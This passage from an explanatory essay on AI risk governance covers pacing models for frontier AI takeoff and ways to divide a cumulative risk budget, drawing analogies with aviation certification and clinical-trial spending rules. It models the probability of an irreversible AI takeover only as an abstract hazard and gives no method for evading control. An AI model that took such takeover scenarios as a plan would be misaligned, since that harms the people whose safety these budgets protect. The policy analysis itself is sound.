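*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*)/*F*′ d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*.

Going half as fast doubles the time spent at each level, which doubles the state hazard. It doesn't change the step hazard, just as halving the steps didn't change the total in the ten-step example. Slowing down reduces the risk only if people learn something useful in the extra time, or if it changes how they move later.

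The numbers in the model come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, since *e*^(−1.386) is one quarter. Gan assumes that half of this is step hazard and half is state hazard, and that three quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range. Because AI speeds up its own development, the full-speed path covers that upper half in the last three months.

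To find out how fast safety knowledge grows, Gan uses another figure from the same example. The AI Futures Project guessed that outside assessors and a cap on risk could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 while the US stayed ahead of China. Gan treats this as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual level. The pause must then cut the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. This works if each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, because a year of it leaves 35.6 percent:

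0.356 × 1.386 + 0.018 = 0.511.

The 0.018 is the state hazard of waiting a year with the weakest AI model, so an early pause adds little risk in this risk model. Late in the takeoff, the same pause can do more harm than good, since the idle AI model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Along the full-speed path, a pause with ordinary safety research has no net benefit after month 15.9.

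### What the pacing models find

Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a limit on the hazard in any month and a 12-month limit on total delay, so that a rival can't catch up. The monthly limit is 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. At the top of the range, the state hazard without any safety knowledge would be 57 times the monthly limit. Safety research would have to halve that hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to that research. Since 30 months are available, no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the example implies.

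Under one policy that does keep them, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the original path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can match its old pace with an eighth of the total instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. The policy works only if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the service.

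| Path | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 75% |
| One-year pause at the start, usual safety research | 30 months | 40% (an input) |
| One-year pause at the start, research computing moved to safety | 30 months | 15% |
| One year of safety research only, then spare computing on safety | 30 months | 2% (8% at 0.69 of the fitted productivity) |

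If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. In that case, a rule that stretches the takeoff to 30 months by cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Forcing companies to do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds its delay near the top of the capability range, where the state hazard is greatest.

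A monthly limit also allows a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. The policies in the table have a much lower total risk because they stay far below the limit most of the time, but the limit doesn't require that. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound the probability of catastrophe directly.

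Two companion papers apply the same equations to competition. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies race for commercial leadership. Each gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. They finish in 18 months with the usual 75 percent risk. If they agreed on the pace best for all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. A company that slows down alone achieves only part of that reduction, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

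*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) covers two countries that agree to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. A follower that would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start would need less than six after two years. The other country then has less time to respond, and deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is sustainable until month 18.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to month 31.8. A pause meant to let safety research catch up may therefore be sustainable for only a limited time.

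### Which assumptions drive these results

The 75 percent figure is illustrative, and Gan notes that the median AI researcher in surveys gives 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes. A lower starting risk leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the monthly limit in proportion. The racing model is more sensitive to its inputs. Gan sets the companies' eagerness to race at a value that makes them put half their computing power into capability research, but no such value exists if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

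The most important assumption is that safety knowledge keeps growing and keeps working. At the usual rate, 18 months of research divide the hazard by about 5, and 69 months divide it by about 380. That difference explains most of the fall from 75 to 4.1 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and methods developed on weak models may fail on strong ones. If half the knowledge is lost as capability rises across the range, learning first requires safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. If research on stronger models is also three times as productive, a pause works best in month 9 rather than at the start.

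All three papers also assume that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. The risk figures for a single company and for the racing companies leave out any danger after the top of the range. The models can show when delay reduces risk and when it doesn't, but their percentages mostly reflect the judgments used as inputs.

### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget is a limit on cumulative risk, set in advance and divided among the steps. If the shares add up to no more than the budget and each step stays within its share, the total risk stays within the budget, even if the steps are not independent.

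The simplest way to divide a total risk is into equal shares, which aviation has done for decades, though for a different purpose. According to the FAA, British regulators who certified the Concorde in the 1960s put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed all catastrophic system failures together a chance of one in 10 million per flight hour. Adding up the risk from every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of one in a billion per flight hour.

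The American guidance adopted this figure in 1982. The figure assumes a hundred such failure conditions, so an aircraft with 300 could meet every individual limit and still have three times the intended total risk. The FAA doesn't treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate, and doesn't accept the number alone if experience shows that a failure can occur.

The regulators divided the risk of one flight hour among its causes but set no limit on the number of hours. At one in 10 million per hour, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have about five such accidents a year. Aviation can accept that because each crash is a separate disaster and flying goes on, which is also why trials can accept DLTs. An AI developer would have to divide its risk budget among both the steps and the kinds of catastrophe. A budget of 1 percent, divided equally over 20 steps and five kinds of catastrophe,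 leaves one in 10,000 for each kind at each step.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose another division, among the data, hardware and models of a single deployed AI system. Their overall test compares only the sums, so one part can exceed its share if another is far enough below its own. That is acceptable for a limit on the total, but it would be a problem if the parts below their shares were the ones that nobody had examined closely.

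Dividing a total risk budget equally among steps requires knowing the number of steps in advance, and it lets a developer get a larger allowance by splitting one step into two. Shrinking shares work for any number of steps. If the first step gets half of the budget, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds the budget. But the tenth step's share of a 1 percent budget is only about one in 100,000, and by then models are likely to be at their most dangerous and perhaps their most valuable.

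Growing shares leave more of the total for those later steps. The AI Futures Project reasons similarly when it suggests setting the monthly cap above the average it expects, because the early stages of a takeoff may carry less risk. But a developer may never reach the later steps, or may reach them with a large unused allowance and be strongly tempted to use it.

### Spending rules from clinical trials

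Statisticians faced a similar problem in the larger trials that test whether a treatment works. Investigators look at the results several times as the data come in. Each look is another chance to declare success by accident, so repeated testing raises the rate of false positives unless investigators correct for it, as DeMets and Lan explain in *Interim analysis*. Older corrections required investigators to fix the number of looks in advance, which was awkward when recruitment was slow or the committee wanted an extra look.

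*Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed that requirement. Investigators choose the total error they will allow, say 5 percent, and a curve that sets how much of it they may use by each point in the trial. At each look, they may use the amount by which the curve has risen since the last one. The limit at a look depends on the looks so far, not on how many will follow.

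They describe an even curve and two others. One saves nearly everything for the end, and with a total of 5 percent it releases less than 0.6 percent by the halfway point. Another releases 62 percent of the total by then, so trials tend to stop earlier. This is how a 1 percent risk budget over five equal steps would look under each, with halving shares for comparison:

| Step | Even | Halving | Early spending | Late spending |
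|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.50% | 0.30% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.23% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.60% |

For AI, the best feature of a spending curve is that it can follow capability instead of the number of steps. A developer that splits a step in two then gets half the share for each part, so splitting doesn't increase the total risk allowed. This suits a threshold at an unknown level of capability, where the risk depends on how much capability increases. In the ten-step example, a 1 percent budget runs out after a tenth of the first step. Whatever the curve, the developer needs warnings or better safeguards to go further.

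The comparison has limits. Statisticians can set each boundary so that the chance of a false positive is exactly what the curve allows, because they know how the data behave if the treatment does nothing. An AI developer can only estimate the crossing risk of its next model, rather than set it to 0.05 percent, and decline to go ahead if the estimate is too high. Also, a trial has a planned end and AI development doesn't, so somebody would have to decide what range of capability the budget covers.

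Lan and DeMets insist that investigators choose the curve before monitoring the data. The same discipline matters for AI, because completing a step safely doesn't restore the part of the risk budget it used. Suppose a developer sets a budget of 1 percent, completes its steps safely, and then gives itself another 1 percent because nothing went wrong. After 20 such budgets, the cumulative risk is again 18 percent, which the original budget was supposed to prevent.

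### Measuring each model against the last

A developer can also lose track of the total risk by changing what it compares each model with. Many AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that the companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The baseline can be a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023, or the present world with the riskiest models already available. If companies switch to the present-world baseline, each model may look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

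If each new model raises the yearly risk by 10 percent over the previous one, each increase may look tolerable, but after 20 models the risk is 6.7 times what it was. A company that updates its baseline with every release would report a 10 percent increase each time, and would see the total growth only by comparing new models with the original baseline.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a version of this that involves several companies. Some safety policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The argument for this is sound, because a second dangerous model adds less harm when people can already use the first. But each company can use the previous company's release to justify its own, and then they all end up following the standard of the least careful company.

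Marginal risk is still worth measuring, partly because, as GovAI notes, it is generally easier to measure than total risk. The problem is that the baseline moves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a principle from European transport regulation under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but only towards safety. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

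### Several developers, one budget

The people at risk don't care which company's model causes a catastrophe, so all developers share one risk budget. If ten companies each keep to 1 percent, the total can reach almost 10 percent. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit of about 1 percent per company per month, with three companies. Over an 18-month takeoff, that adds up to 42 percent, close to the project's estimate of 40 percent. If the rules lengthen the takeoff to 30 months, the total at the same monthly risk is 60 percent. The project calls its threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the one-in-a-billion limit in aviation.

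Someone also has to divide the risk budget among the companies, and every method has a drawback. With equal shares, a newcomer either gets no allowance or takes part of everyone else's. If companies draw on a common pool, each has a reason to hurry before the others use it up.

National budgets have the same problem. In the two-country model, Gan identifies two rules that lower the leading country's own risk but raise the world's: a monthly limit on risk and a ban on using the newest models for research. Both delay the leader, which lets a less careful rival catch up at a dangerous stage. A regulator that counted only domestic risk would judge both rules successful.

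### Probabilities too small to measure

Any risk budget strict enough to be reassuring requires estimates that nobody can check against experience. After twenty safe steps in a row, the risk per step could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A developer would need about 6,000 safe steps to show in the same way that the risk per step is below 0.05 percent. Capability tests can't settle the question either when they would have to catch almost every dangerous step.

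*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't even list the catastrophes they would assign probabilities to, because many are unanticipated. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe could unfold, while another group independently estimates how likely and how damaging each would be, much as an insurer would. This may catch dangers that a developer's own tests miss, but the paper does not claim that it can remove the deepest uncertainty.

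The AI Futures Project would rely on several outside assessors with the same access as employees, and take a weighted average of their estimates. It admits that such judgments are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe. The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put the risk of a step at 0.01, 0.1 and 5 percent. The ordinary average is 1.7 percent, almost all of it from the third assessor. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 0.17 percent. Under a limit of 1 percent, the company could take the step if the regulator used the geometric mean but not if it used the ordinary average, so the regulator would have to choose the method before seeing the estimates.
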